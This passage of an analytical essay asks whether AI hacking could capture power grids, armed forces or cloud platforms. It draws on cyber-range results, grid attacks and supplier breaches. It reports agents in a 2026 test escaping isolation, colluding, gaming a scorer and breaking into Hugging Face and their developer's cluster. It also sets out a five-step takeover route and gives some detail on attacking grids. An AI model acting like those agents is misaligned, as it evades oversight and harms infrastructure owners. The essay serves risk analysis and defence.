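John Doyle and colleagues replied in 2005 that engineers do not build the real internet this way. A router, the device that passes traffic from one link to another, has a limited total capacity, so it can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers use routers with a few very fast links in the core. The routers with the most links tend to sit near the edge, where they gather traffic from homes and offices. An attacker who destroyed them would cut off those homes and offices but leave the core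 running.

The reply weakens the case for using link counts to identify decisive assets, but it doesn't show that the internet has no such assets. A software supplier with few physical connections may still be a hub in the network of who depends on whose products, as the faulty update of 2024 showed. Mapping those dependencies is harder than counting cables, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the hubs are well defended. Their defence depends on their owners, and a small supplier may underspend on security.

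### What AI can now break into

The attacker's skill is fixed in all the calculations, but AI may be making skilled work plentiful enough to use against many hardened systems at once.

Much of the best public evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May 2026 for two ranges without defenders, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covers the newest and hardest range.

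| Range | What it simulates | Steps | Defences | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company's network | 32 | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | 7 | No active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company doing sensitive research | No set number, because AISI planted no route | Hardened, with automated protection but no responders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

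The Last Ones is a simulation with about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. No model had done so before April 2026. The Decoder reported that by the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was close to completing it in full.

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network with separate parts for ordinary business, administration and research. Administrators had to use a dedicated workstation, and the range signed or encrypted internal traffic. A model started outside the network with no account and had to gain administrative control of the research part without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and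 cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had spent five months on the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The most informative comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which could nearly finish an undefended network but failed every attempt at the hardened one. The hardening stopped that model but not the models that followed it within months. The results are also nearly all-or-nothing, as one would expect if the same obstacle decides most attempts. A thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might have done no better than a few, while one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have been enough. Repetition should help more on Cooling Tower, where a model that succeeds 3 times in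 10 would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

This supports half of the hardened-target argument, because numbers without skill did not get through a well-built network. But the argument also relies on skill being too expensive to use everywhere, and at the median price of $168, a thousand attacks of this kind would cost only about $168,000. An attacker who could pay that would no longer have to choose between breadth and depth. For networks like this one, that would greatly weaken premise (3), that breadth reaches only weakly defended systems.

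It is unclear how many important networks resemble the one in Zero Energy, which mainly tested separation out of the four defences described earlier. The range ran on ordinary office software, with no custom industrial equipment, and no employee had to approve anything. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security team or other responder, human or AI, to act on an alarm. In the invented example, adding alarms with a responder cut the attacker's chance from 63 per cent to 9 per cent, but AISI's ranges have so far left out this defence. AISI noted in April that models in its earlier ranges were not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. In May it said it was working on adding active defences.

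Other features of the test also made the task easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which is the right choice for measuring what a misaligned AI could do, but it makes the results weak evidence of what ordinary users can do with the public versions. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons. Zorz reports that a mistake in setting up the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. That mistake makes the hacking less impressive, but it is also a warning about separation, because parts of the network were easier to reach than planned even though specialists had designed it to resist intruders and a national security agency had helped review it.

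Real networks differ from the range in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. They are bigger, and their old equipment, forgotten accounts and careless users would help an attacker. Most now rely on cloud services for logins and security, which the range did not include. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might also have improved the models' results. The 12 out of 12 result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what GPT-6.2 Astra could do elsewhere.

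Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how well models found unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated Easy, 30 per cent of those rated Medium and 39 per cent of those rated Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any rated Elite, the top grade. The grades can't be a precise measure of difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. But the failures on Elite are evidence that some targets were still beyond a model that got into Zero Energy in every run it completed. These figures may already understate what the best models can do, because GPT-6 Astra's successor is considerably faster and cheaper on Zero Energy.

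OpenAI now rates the hacking ability of both GPT-6 Astra models "Critical", and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under criteria OpenAI set out before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears mainly on this second condition. A model could meet that condition, and so be rated Critical, without being able to break into a working power grid.

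The evidence is thinnest for industrial systems. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, but that range was small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold. Those results are from May, before the Astra models. Models have since improved enormously on office networks and have probably improved on industrial ones too. But Zero Energy contains no turbines or pumps, so success there doesn't establish that a model could operate such equipment once inside.

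How long a target stays hard to breach may matter more than how hard it is to breach today. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat both trends. Owners of decisive assets often replace equipment over years or decades. If attackers' skill doubles several times between replacements, a hardened system can become easy to breach without anyone changing it.

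The change has so far been smaller outside the laboratory. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, September 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Those cases are evidence about weakly defended systems. Martin also reports that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of the NCSC still expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

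Defenders may be finding many of the flaws first, which would explain the calm. Another possible explanation is that companies still control the most capable models and restrict how people use them, but that may not last. AISI found in July that the best models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If that gap stayed the same, a downloadable model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would arrive by about spring 2027, though AISI cautions that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

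## Could a broad campaign capture power grids or military forces?

Steckler argues that even if an AI had total control of the power grid, this would do little to US Army soldiers. Assuming total control is already a large concession. Hackers have cut off electricity to parts of a country for a few hours, but there is no public record of anyone using a hack to take over a national grid and run it.

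### Who runs a power grid

Power stations generate electricity, transmission lines carry it long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines deliver it locally. Separate companies often own these systems, and a system operator coordinates them. In Texas, for example, the system operator, the transmission companies and the distribution companies have to work together to reconnect customers after emergency cuts (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*). Some grids also cross borders. The operators of several Nordic countries, for instance, share the job of keeping one grid stable.

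Most of that job is keeping supply equal to demand from second to second, because a grid stores very little energy. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Generators disconnect themselves if the frequency strays too far, since running at the wrong speed can damage them. Each disconnection makes the shortage worse, so a local fault can grow into a national blackout. Operators therefore keep reserves ready, and the transmission network has to keep working after the loss of any one power station or line. Distribution networks have less backup, but when one fails, only a neighbourhood or a town loses power.

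An AI might want to run a grid to power its own data centres while cutting off an army base. It would then have to balance supply and demand continuously. It would need lasting access to control rooms at many firms, an understanding of equipment from many manufacturers, and a way to deal with engineers who can drive to a substation and work the switches by hand. Causing a blackout is much easier, because the attacker only has to make enough equipment fail at once.

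### Attacks on Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and substations. The report traces the groundwork as far back as May 2014, 19 months earlier, but NDTV reported that the attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes.

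Customers got their power back much sooner than the companies restored their systems. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attack disconnected 30 of one company's substations for three hours and forced operators to switch to manual mode. More than two months later, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a US government team quoted by Tripwire (2016). A second attack, on 17 December 2016, left part of Kyiv without power for over an hour.

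Both attacks relied on deep access to their targets. The 2015 attackers prepared for more than a year and a half to attack three companies, and they briefly controlled those companies' equipment. But they used that control only to switch equipment off, and they lost it once staff stopped relying on the computers.

An attack on Poland ten years later was much broader. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. At the heat-and-power plant,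 where there had been signs of intruders for months, security software blocked the destructive program when the attackers tried to run it.

The attackers' access to the farms might have let them interrupt generation as well, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) estimates the combined capacity of the affected sites at about 1.2 gigawatts.

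The attackers got further at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attackers shut down its steam turbine and its water treatment system. The plant's operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. The weakness they found was common in Poland, and they believe it is widespread abroad. Shared flaws like this one can cause supposedly separate targets to fail together.

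CERT Polska and the industrial security firm Dragos point to different hacking groups, but Western governments have linked both groups to Russian intelligence. Even a skilled team that reached more than 30 energy sites in one day did not cause a blackout. That is encouraging for defenders, but Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why similar attacks may cause blackouts in the future. Small wind and solar sites are multiplying. Their owners build them on thin margins and run them remotely, many are too small for the security rules that cover large plants, and they often have identical configurations. Dragos thinks access like this could cause real outages if attackers understood individual sites better or reached many more at once.

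AI might help attackers study many sites in detail. Studying 30 sites this way is slow work for people, but one AI model has already completed AISI's small, undefended simulation of an industrial control system. If an attacker could study each wind farm as closely as attackers studied the Ukrainian companies in 2015, a broad campaign might turn off far more generation than Poland stood to lose.

### Could hacked appliances upset a grid?

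An attacker might also unbalance a grid by hacking the appliances that draw power from it, without breaking into the grid itself. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker switching on many hacked internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters at the same time. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1 per cent rise in demand overloaded some lines, whose failure overloaded others, until 263 lines had failed and 86 per cent of demand had lost its supply.

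That would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 Polish households. The Mirai botnet grew to about 600,000 devices within a few months in 2016, although most were devices such as cameras, which use little power. If Soltan and colleagues were right, premise (2) of the hardened-target argument would be doubtful for grids, because an attacker could bring down a well-defended system through devices that hardly anyone defends.

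Huang and colleagues did not believe the Polish result. Texas keeps about 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1 per cent of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. A grid that collapsed after a 1 per cent rise in demand would also collapse after losing a large power station, and the rules require grids to survive such a loss. They suspected that the modelled grid did not meet that requirement. They also objected that the 2018 simulations left out much of the equipment for containing such failures. Real protective devices disconnect an overloaded line only after a delay. If the frequency drops too low, automatic controls cut off blocks of customers, sparing places like hospitals, so that the rest of the grid can recover.

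They then added this equipment to a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Maksud and Lakshminarayana ran a comparable test in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025), using a model of Britain's grid released by the grid's operator.

| Study | Simulated grid | Sudden rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small model of the western US grid | 30% | All generators disconnect |
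| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008 | 1% | 86% of demand loses its supply |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 1% | Nobody loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 10% | Automatic cuts to 5% of demand, then stable |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 30% | Grid splits into separate parts; automatic cuts to 25% of demand; no general blackout |
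| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | Britain | About 2.6% | Automatic cuts to 5% of demand, then stable |

An attacker would need more than 8 million air conditioners in the region for the 10 per cent rise and about 24 million for the 30 per cent rise. The attacker could keep trying, but each round of automatic cuts would also switch off some of the hacked appliances. In the British model, adding 500 megawatts of fast-responding batteries meant that an attack had to be 50 per cent larger to trigger the cuts.

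The later studies suggest that a general blackout would be much harder to cause, but that smaller outages are still quite plausible. They assume that the grid's protections work, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some real blackouts happened because a wrongly configured device failed to act when it should have. Huang and colleagues also assume that the attacker spreads the hacked appliances evenly across the grid, and a different distribution might do more damage.

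The later *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) dropped this last assumption. It confirmed that evenly spread attacks rarely cause a blackout in simulation, but found that an attacker who knew the state of the grid in detail succeeded far more often, and with fewer devices. Its main example is a model with only 39 nodes, so the exact success rates may not carry over to a national grid. Still, the comparison suggests that a mass of hacked appliances becomes a serious threat mainly when the attacker also understands the grid as an engineer would. That understanding was scarce in 2018, but a capable AI might have it for every grid in the world. In that case, the reassuring results depend partly on assuming an attacker who lacks it.

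Defenders can adapt too. Shekari and colleagues describe a change to the automatic cuts that would make the better-informed attack less likely to work. Route Fifty (2019) reported on algorithms that rearrange power flows in advance. With them, a test grid could withstand a 9 per cent jump in demand, but its operating costs were about 6 per cent higher.

The number of suitable devices is also growing, and firms called aggregators now adjust thousands of batteries, heat pumps and car chargers at once to help balance the grid. Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, estimate this flexible capacity at 1,747 megawatts in Sweden in 2025 and conclude that it could be enough to disrupt the national grid. "Disrupt" has to be read in a weak sense, because the grid has withstood a larger loss. In April 2023 Sweden suddenly lost 2,130 megawatts of generation, including two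 nuclear reactors. The frequency fell to 49.3 hertz within eight seconds, then recovered without reaching 48.8 hertz, the level at which automatic power cuts start.

The simulations in the Swedish study support the same reading. In them, the frequency falls by roughly 0.06 hertz for each 1 per cent of generation that the attacker offsets. If that relationship holds for larger attacks, an attacker would need to offset about 19 per cent, or some 3,300 megawatts, to trigger the automatic cuts. That is nearly twice the flexible capacity of 2025, and no attacker is likely to control all of that capacity. But Sweden expects to have 8,000 megawatts of flexible capacity by 2030, almost a third of its forecast demand, so the margin may not last.

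Aggregators also matter because an attacker who broke into one would not have to hack the heat pumps one by one. An aggregator is a network hub, and how well it is defended depends on a company that may be young and small. The British government plans security rules for firms that control large amounts of demand. If the rules work, an attacker who wants to use an aggregator to control unprotected appliances will have to break into something more like a hardened target.

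### After a blackout

If an attacker did black out a whole country, people would restart the grid. Huang and colleagues write that this takes days of coordination for a large grid. In the meantime, the AI's own data centres would be running on backup generators and whatever fuel was on site.

The AI might get more from threatening blackouts than from causing them, but threats of this kind have a poor record. Starting in October 2022, Russia attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones, and did far more damage than any hacker has done to a grid. Ukraine did not surrender during the three winters of blackouts that followed. A government facing an AI might be less determined, or might concede something short of surrender. Still, an AI that planned to rule by causing blackouts would be relying on people to react very differently from the Ukrainians.

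### Commanding an army

An army is even harder to control through its computers. An intruder in a military network might read plans, delete supply records or send a false order, but the order would have no effect unless a soldier believed it and was willing to carry it out. A commander who receives a strange order, such as one to fire on their own capital, can telephone someone to check. One forged order might succeed in the confusion of a crisis, but to command the army from then on, the intruder would need soldiers to keep obeying after people had begun checking their orders with one another.

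Uncrewed weapons need fewer of these people, but they still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. For this reason Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. Armed forces also keep the systems that command nuclear weapons off public networks, and US procedures require at least two people to act together before a launch. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch authority.

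Isolation does not make weapons secure. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five years of the Pentagon's own security tests. Testers, often using simple tools, had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. In 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing but that the government had signed some weapons contracts without cybersecurity requirements.

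These audits are the best public evidence against premise (2) as it applies to armed forces. They seem to conflict with Steckler's account of an army unit whose equipment hackers could barely affect, but the two may be describing different equipment. The audits covered new weapons that depend heavily on software, while much of an ordinary army unit's equipment is old, and a truck with no network connection is difficult to hack. If so, armed forces will become more vulnerable to hacking as they modernise.

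The tests also involved one system at a time. The testers were authorised to be there, and some had information that an outsider would have to steal. A weapon that an intruder controls is still in a hangar or on a ship's deck, where its crew can disconnect it. An AI could probably disable some modern weapons by breaking into their systems, and might misuse a few before people reacted, but it would need the crews to fight a war with them.

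### The civilian services that armies use

Military forces rely on civilian infrastructure that their own security does little to protect. US bases depend heavily on the civilian power grid, and military offices use civilian telephone networks and commercial cloud services. Forces going overseas travel over ordinary railways and through commercial ports, so an attacker who cannot disable a tank may still be able to stop it from reaching its ship.

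China appears to have planned around this dependence. In February 2024, US security agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has major US bases in the western Pacific. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Many of the targets made little sense for spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. US intelligence agencies had separately judged that Chinese attacks on infrastructure would aim to slow the deployment of American forces, cause panic and interfere with decisions. China denies responsibility.

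Volt Typhoon is a real example of going around a hardened target. One of the world's most capable states wanted a way to hinder the US military, and it spent years breaking into ports and water companies. The campaign also shows that footholds in ordinary infrastructure can last a long time. Nobody knows how much these footholds would have achieved, because there are no public reports of the group using them to shut anything down.

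But China's plan makes sense because China has a navy. Delaying American reinforcements by two weeks could decide a war over Taiwan if Chinese forces were landing there in the meantime. An AI with no forces would face the same army two weeks later. Distance would also help the AI less, because troops need ports and airfields to cross the Pacific, but the National Guard could reach a data centre in Virginia by road. As with the satellite outages, denial would mainly help an AI that already had forces, or one that needed only a short time to finish something else.

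### AI weapons that escape

States may give this sort of mission to AI, and Dubber and Lazar fear that the resulting cyberweapons could escape control. Governments already threaten each other's infrastructure because the prospect of losing power or water puts strong pressure on a country. An autonomous weapon would make the threat cheaper, and it might especially appeal to small states without nuclear weapons as a "cyber dead hand" that would strike back even if an enemy had destroyed the government that built it. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into fielding such weapons before testing them properly. An escaped weapon could copy itself across many countries, and seizing any single machine would not stop it. They say there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

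Dubber and Lazar argue that malicious software does not need to be clever to do great harm, in response to the objection that AI agents are too brittle to run a long campaign without supervision. WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017, together caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. They also argue that banning AI cyberweapons would be difficult because the weapons are cheap and states could easily deny owning them. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a state that revealed which flaws its weapon used would make the weapon worthless.

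The first reply is convincing about damage but not about control. A weapon that a state built to threaten power stations would be designed to disable infrastructure that is often better protected than an office. Its makers would have little reason to teach it to balance a grid for years or manage the people who repair it, though a general-purpose AI given a specialised job might learn to do so. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping manual controls and paper records in case a weapon does escape. Manual control helped Ukraine's operators restore power in 2015, which suggests that this is good advice.

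AI cyberweapons could also cause a nuclear war that nobody intended. If they make hacking easier, states will have reason to enter each other's military networks more often. Some radars, satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an intrusion aimed at one could accidentally interfere with the other. Leaders who suddenly lost part of their warning system might think a nuclear attack had begun, and they could have only minutes to check. Isolated computers and two-person rules would do little to stop a launch that a president ordered because of a false alarm.

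An accidental war would not put an AI in power, and an AI that still depended on people for chips and electricity would probably end up worse off. War would help a takeover only if the AI could recover faster than the survivors, as in the U3 scenario. But this is the only case here in which a clumsy intrusion by an AI with no takeover plan could do irreversible global harm.

### Control and denial so far

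The only public evidence that attackers can take control of power grids or weapons is a few hours at three Ukrainian power companies and a day's work on one weapon in a Pentagon test. In both cases, small, skilled teams got deep into a few systems, and neither attack gave anyone a working grid or a fighting unit to use afterwards.

There is more evidence for denial, but the largest blackouts that hackers have caused also came from deep intrusions. The broad part of the Polish attack cut off contact with wind and solar farms, but they kept producing electricity. The only evidence on attacks through appliances comes from simulations, in which most of the grid usually survives. A national blackout becomes much more plausible if AI can study every site and every grid as closely as the attackers in Ukraine studied three companies, and premise (3) would then fail for denial. For control, the AI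 would still need engineers to keep the grid running and soldiers to follow its orders, and no number of footholds would provide them.

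## Could it capture cloud platforms and the largest AI clusters?

A small team of administrators can manage a cloud with millions of computers, whereas a national power grid takes thousands of people to run. The administrators work through the cloud's control plane, the administrative layer that manages all its machines and accounts. An AI that captured the control plane could gain access to every machine without breaking into each one separately. It would also need far less human cooperation than an AI that captured a grid or an army, because computers carry out a valid administrator's command no matter who gives it.

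Both views of hacking partly fit control planes. Their owners usually defend them well, so they belong on any short list of hardened targets. But a failure there can reach every customer, so an attacker who breaks into one through depth may gain as many machines as a very broad campaign. Some software suppliers are in a similar position, because their customers' computers install updates automatically. The hardened-target argument therefore depends more on premise (2), that the decisive assets are well defended.

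### Four failures at widely used suppliers

| Case | Possible reach | Actual reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds update, 2020 | About 18,000 organisations | About 100 companies and nine US federal agencies | Spying |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Almost any Exchange Online email account | 22 organisations and over 500 people | Stolen email |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software | About 8.5 million computers | Accidental outage |
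| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Almost every organisation using Entra ID | Apparently none | Fixed before any known attack |

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the hackers went deeper into fewer than 1 per cent of those networks, probably because each deep intrusion took up skilled people's time and raised the chance that someone would notice. One of the victims, a security firm, discovered the campaign about nine months after the bad updates began.

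In the 2023 case, a hacking group linked to China obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to confirm a user's identity, and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the key, combined with another flaw, could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

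The review is strong evidence against assuming that important systems are well defended. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but was still accepting it two years later. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using records that Microsoft provided only to customers on a premium plan. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Access to email would not have given an AI anywhere to run, but it would have been useful for blackmail or for learning what governments planned.

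The flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that controls who can log in to an organisation's systems and what they can do there, came closer to opening a control plane. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw could have given an attacker complete access to every organisation using the service, except probably those in separate national clouds. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw could’ve allowed hackers to compromise* reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and that nobody appears to have exploited it.

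Mollema told Microsoft about the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days, according to The Stack. Microsoft could fix it that quickly because the service is centralised. If thousands of organisations had each run their own copy of the software, many would have taken months to update it. The outcome depended on who found the flaw first, and an AI searching for flaws might have found it before Mollema.

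In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. People had to repair many of the crashed computers on site, so recovery took days. An attacker who controlled a similar update system might be able to disable machines just as quickly, or take control of some of them instead.

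No attacker in these cases gained control of a huge number of machines and kept it. The two groups of spies used only a small part of the access they had, and both campaigns ended when they were discovered. An AI might use such access everywhere at once, before anyone could react, but then every customer would have a reason to investigate. The provider would still own the buildings and could disconnect or rebuild the machines. A captured cloud could therefore give an AI a great deal of computing power for a short time, but the AI could keep it only if the owner failed to notice or was unable to respond.

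### How well do companies defend AI clusters?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together as one computer. An intruder might want to steal a model's weights from the cluster or use its chips. The intruder can run stolen weights somewhere else, but an AI that wants to use a large cluster has to run its work there without the owner stopping it.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed a scale for the first danger in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, which differ in the attackers that a company could probably stop:

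1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations;
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

In 2024 RAND judged that the top level was not yet achievable. The scale was designed for human attackers, and a misaligned AI doesn't fit easily into it. An AI that works for the company is an insider, which suggests level 3. But a human insider is usually one person, who sleeps and can go to prison, while a company may run thousands of copies of an AI around the clock. Security that is adequate against a dishonest employee might not stop them.

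Companies publish too little about their security for outsiders to place them on the scale with confidence, but two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of where the weaknesses are. The first was a broad attack through TanStack, a widely used set of free software components. Apostol reports in *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact* that it reached two employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, altered its software or compromised its production systems. This is what we would expect if the hardened-target argument is right, since the broad attack gained two footholds at the edge of the company and apparently went no further. The second incident began inside the company and went much further.

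### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a model working on a task with software tools. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible.

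OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

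Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers without completing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets, and verified that the company's published software was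 clean. Hugging Face is a widely used supplier, so an altered model could have spread to its users. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

They also attacked their developer, OpenAI. By 19 July agents had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual computers used in such tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI noticed unusual activity the same day and began removing the agents' access within hours. The company says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked.

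Having many agents helped more here than in the earlier examples, which assumed independent attempts. When one agent found a way forward, it could tell the others, and hundreds could continue from there. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. So a large group can get deep into one defended target if its members share what they learn and the defender reacts slowly.

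OpenAI reacted slowly. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and removed the access it knew about. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement only on 20 July, about a week after the breach.

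The tests also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented this attack. They are weaker evidence that such precautions would stop agents that know about them and are trying to get around them.

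OpenAI has since added separate layers of isolation for its riskiest work, and it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face. But it depends on the monitor recognising the danger and on staff then pausing the activity, which the June team did not do.

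### From an AI company to hard power

An AI that a company builds and uses starts behind the company's outer defences. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already warned that agents might sabotage safety work and set up an unauthorised deployment on their developer's own servers. After helping to investigate the July incident, Ajeya Cotra described on Planned Obsolescence how such a deployment might grow into a takeover:

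1. Agents establish a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might expose it.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make them loyal to it.
4. The company hands more of its work to these models, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces may by then depend completely on the company's systems, which would let the group seize hard power.

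Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. Some readers took this to mean that a takeover might be six months away. Cotra then explained that the six-month estimate is for when leading agents will probably be *able* to establish a rogue deployment. That is only step 1, and the later steps have no date.

The number of footholds would hardly matter on this route, because the company itself gives the AI access to its cluster and keeps supplying it with chips.

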